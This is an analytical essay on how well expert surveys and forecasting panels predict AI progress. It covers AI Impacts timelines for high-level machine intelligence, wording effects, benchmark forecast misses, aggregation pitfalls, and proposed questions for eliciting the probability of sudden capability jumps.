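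Experts can fail to foresee abrupt gains in their own field. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". By 1939 specialists had an advantage over outsiders because someone had found a mechanism for releasing that power. Whether AI experts now have a similar advantage depends on which experts take part in the surveys and what questions they answer. Their past forecasts give some evidence.

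### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). For the 2023 survey, they listed everyone who had published at six leading venues the year before, found email addresses for 92% of them, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to reply. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, but it also means that most had little practice with the question.

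AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from. These researchers are the most likely to know about unpublished results.

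The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs and average the curves year by year. If three people's curves give 90%, 40% and 5% for 2040, the group's probability for 2040 is 45%. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%. Other respondents answer a second question, about when machines could do every occupation.

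| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date has moved further than the table suggests. If respondents in 2016 had assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI and learned nothing since, the median wait would still have been 45 years in 2024, putting the date at 2069. Changes in the sample probably explain little of the shift between 2022 and 2023, because in 2023 respondents from the two venues used in 2022 answered much like the rest.

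Researchers in the later surveys expected machines to be able to do everything sooner than the 2016 group had, but they expected 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 to take longer. The 18 tasks included folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel.

### The effect of wording

Half of the 2023 respondents named the years in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the wording alone moved the date by 17 years. That is more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which they could detect only because they used the same mix of wordings both times.

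The gap between the table's two columns is even larger. Machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job, yet in 2023 the date for all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, and in 2024 it was 56 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents to the occupations question first had to think about specific jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder.

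A third estimate comes from asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered 35% of the distance, the rest would take 10 × 0.65 / 0.35 = 18.6 years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, shorter than the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level. A projection that allowed for acceleration would be shorter still, since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 17% said that it had been slower.

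Wording probably matters even more for small probabilities, and most estimates of a large jump would be small. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Grace and colleagues report that two versions of the question produced answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. People gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but a survey that reports a 1% chance of a jump should show that the answer stays similar when the question is reworded.

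### Questions about abrupt gains

A forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) tells us little about jumps in capability, because steady progress and a sudden breakthrough could both lead to HLMI in 2042. A few surveys have asked directly about the speed of change.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within two years, and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30. AI Impacts has asked a similar question since 2016, about AI vastly better than people at all professions. The median for two years after HLMI was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Since the median stayed at 10% for a decade, even after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, respondents may have chosen it more as a customary way of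 saying "unlikely" than as a calculated probability.

AI Impacts also asked whether AI that did nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "even chance". A separate question asked about a dramatic rise in the pace of technology after HLMI, and the median respondent gave it a 20% chance within two years and 80% within thirty. These answers are roughly consistent. A constant yearly chance that gives 20% over two years gives 43% over five, which counts as an even chance on the survey's scale. It would give 96% over thirty years, so the lower answer of 80% suggests that the typical respondent allows for the possibility that the rise never comes.

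All these questions assume that HLMI already exists, so the answers cannot give the probability of a jump next year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that comes closer. Participants estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

The event is less extreme than it sounds. Epoch estimated that ECI scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024. If that rate also held back to 2018, which the index does not cover, six years of progress was 48 points. The current trend gives 28 points in two years, so the event requires only 20 more, or about 17 months of extra progress at the current rate. A smooth acceleration would also count, so the answers cover slope changes as well as abrupt steps.

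FRI asked its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about scenarios for AI progress by 2030. According to the summary of results in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives a 23% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outdoes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures. Slow progress gets 28%. A commenter argued that the summary misreports what respondents answered. Scenario questions are prone to this problem because they can ask for either the probability of a scenario or the share of experts who will later say that it came true. A forecaster could expect 23% of a panel to vote for "rapid" in 2030 and still think that it has almost no chance of winning the vote. The "rapid" scenario also combines several abilities, and AI may well outdo software engineers years before it cures a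 cancer.

A poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 provides further indirect evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These groups total 66%, yet 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% either expect such a breakthrough within five years or hold contradictory views. For superintelligence, the share who think a breakthrough is necessary rises to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité*. With 103 respondents, the margin of error on figures near 50% is about ±10 points.

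### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the following June. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; the MMLU exam; a test of recognising actions in videos; and a test of classifying images altered to fool the model. The table compares the group's forecasts with the results and includes a question from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

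| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition score, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images score, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, experts | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, superforecasters | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |

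The best score on the MATH benchmark was about 7% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold. They expected more progress on altered images than occurred.

The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by almost four to one. It does not show that the experts knew more, because anyone who gives higher probabilities to everything will look better whenever something happens. Under the Brier score, always forecasting 8.6% beats always forecasting 2.3% if such events happen more than about 5.5% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. For the pilot study's event, which the experts put at 20% and the superforecasters at 8%, the midpoint is 14%. Testing whether the experts knew more would take many similar questions, including those where nothing happened.

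In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel between 2025 and 2035. They expected it to take about 20 years longer to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, which implies a date around 2050. If Noam Brown is right that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, their forecast for mathematics was too late by more than two decades.

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest compared answers to an open survey with what happened, in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. These results are better evidence about ordinary progress than about jumps, because forecasting benchmarks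 a year ahead is easier than forecasting high-level machine intelligence, and 2025 had no surprise as large as the one on the MATH benchmark in 2022.

Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts in LEAP. The median member of the public predicted that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the experts predicted 18%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Those executives have seen unpublished results, but they also have products to sell and money to raise, so their optimism is hard to interpret.

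### Why past misses do not give a correction

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Yet adding the average past miss to every new forecast can make forecasts less accurate. In Steinhardt's contest, the MATH forecast was too low by 1.94 in log-odds. Adding 1.94 to the log-odds of the MMLU forecast gives 90%, when the true result was 67.5%, so the corrected forecast would have missed by 23 points, compared with 10 for the original. On altered images, any upward correction would have made the forecast worse.

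The misses also share causes. The record scores on MATH and MMLU in 2022 both came from better-trained language models, so a forecaster who underestimated those models got both questions wrong for one reason. Reasoning training later produced surprising gains on many benchmarks at once. Related misses, like sibling models, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), ten misses provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. They support the claim that forecasters failed to foresee one development, but can't be used to estimate how far off forecasters will be when that development is already in the data.

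Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier predicted AGI dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it. These methods are less independent than this argument implies, because researchers, traders and modellers all saw ChatGPT and read the same benchmark charts. One piece of news can therefore shift all their forecasts in the same direction.

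Forecasters also revise their forecasts as they learn. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in early 2025, as Grace and colleagues note. Extrapolating that shift would have predicted a date earlier than 2031, but in July 2026 the platform's list of questions showed October 2032.

### What an average hides

Suppose half of a panel expects HLMI in 2028 and half expects it in 2060. The average of their dates is 2044, which nobody on the panel predicted. Averaging whole probability curves, as AI Impacts does, preserves both views, but readers can't see them if a newspaper reports only the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

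That year can also be very unstable. In the invented panel below, members of the early camp are fairly sure of their date (a standard deviation of one year), and members of the late camp are less sure (ten years).

| Share of the panel in the early camp | Average of the two dates | Year in which the combined curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2047 | 2050 |
| 45% | 2046 | 2047 |
| 50% | 2044 | 2031 |
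| 55% | 2042 | 2029 |
| 60% | 2041 | 2029 |

If one panel member in ten switches from the late group to the early group, the early share rises from 45% to 55% and the headline date moves from 2047 to 2029. A large shift between two surveys may therefore mean that a few people changed their minds completely or that everyone changed theirs a little, and the two cases call for different responses.

Experts on real panels do divide into camps. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to progress from assisting with AI development to doing it autonomously, but they disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Sarma and colleagues add that people in the same organisation often reach very different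 conclusions from the same data. Some of this disagreement therefore comes from judgement and would remain even if everyone could see the unpublished results.

A panel's median forecast can hide a minority that expects a jump. If 10% of a panel gives a jump a 60% chance and the rest give it 2%, the median is 2% and the mean is 7.8%. A planner should want to know that the minority exists and why it expects a jump, particularly if its members work on the newest models.

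The mean of a panel's forecasts can stay too close to the prior when members hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a jump has a 5% prior probability and five insiders at different companies have each seen a different result that triples the odds. Each of them says 14%, so the average is also 14%. Someone who had seen all five results would multiply the odds by 3^5 = 243 and say 93%. If the five had all seen the same result, 14% would be correct. The panel's answers are identical in the two cases, so whoever combines them has to find out what evidence each member used.

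### Experts beside statistical models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared past expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from simple models that used only time or cumulative production. They checked both against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because policy and markets changed across the whole energy sector.

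The experts' main fault was overconfidence, which a forecaster can partly correct by widening the experts' ranges. The shared underestimate is more worrying for forecasting jumps, because experts could in principle have foreseen the structural change that a trend line could not capture, and on the whole they did not. Energy costs have longer records than AI scores, which helps the models, so the ranking might differ for a series as short as the ECI.

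Statistical models and human forecasters give competing dates for AGI, and there is no outcome yet to test them against. Among the approaches that Grace and colleagues list, the models' median dates range from 2052 to after the year 3000, and most of the judgement-based medians fall between 2031 and 2060.

The forecasts for the pilot study's event can at least be compared with the earlier jump simulation with a power-law tail. In that simulation, the record had a 14% chance of being one year of progress ahead of the trend after two years, and a 5% chance of being two years ahead. The event is a lead of 17 months, so its probability in the simulation should lie between 5% and 14%. The superforecasters' 8% is within that range, and the experts' 20% is above it. The agreement between the simulation and the superforecasters is weak support for either, because the simulation depends on someone's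 judgement that AI has had one jump in seven years, and the superforecasters may have reasoned in much the same way.

### Asking for the probability of a jump

A better approach would be to ask a panel for the probabilities that the ECI record on 1 January 2028 will be at least 184, 198 and 212. Epoch's September line reaches 184 on that date, so records of 198 and 212 would be one and two years ahead of the line. To give a probability for each threshold, panelists have to consider unusually large gains, which they can ignore when asked only for a best guess.

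A lead can still build up gradually, so the panel also needs a question about single releases. It could be asked for the chance that some model released in 2027 beats every earlier model by at least 10 points, within four months of the previous record. The average step between the ECI's 20 records has been about 2.5 points. Even at twice the present rate, four months of steady progress would add only 9.3 points, so such a release would be hard to explain without a jump or a change in what companies choose to release. The panel could also be asked where the record will be a year after such a release, to distinguish people who expect a level shift from those who expect a slope change.

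Conditional questions can show whether a forecaster's answers are coherent. In the pilot study, the forecasters' estimate of the chance of a rapid gain rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts had already said 20% without that condition. Someone who put the chance at 8% overall and 18% given the condition could give the condition itself at most a 44% chance, because 0.44 × 18% already accounts for the whole 8%. If they gave the condition a 20% chance, they would have to put the chance of a rapid gain without it at 5.5%. A panel member who rejects these implications must have made a mistake in one of the original answers.

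The organisers should split the panel at random and word the questions differently for each half. The answer options should include small probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The organisers should also publish every response anonymously and note whether the respondent had seen unreleased models.

It would take about 300 independent questions, or 75 years at one a quarter, to tell whether a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of a jump in capability is more accurate than one who gives 10%. Ordinary benchmark forecasts provide a quicker check on overconfidence. If a panel's 90% ranges contain only 70% of outcomes, about 28 of 40 independent forecasts would have outcomes within their ranges instead of the expected 36, a shortfall of more than four standard deviations. A panel that fails this test has ranges that are too narrow even for normal years, so its low probabilities for a jump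 deserve little trust. Passing would be less informative, because a panel can be right about normal years and still not know how often jumps occur.
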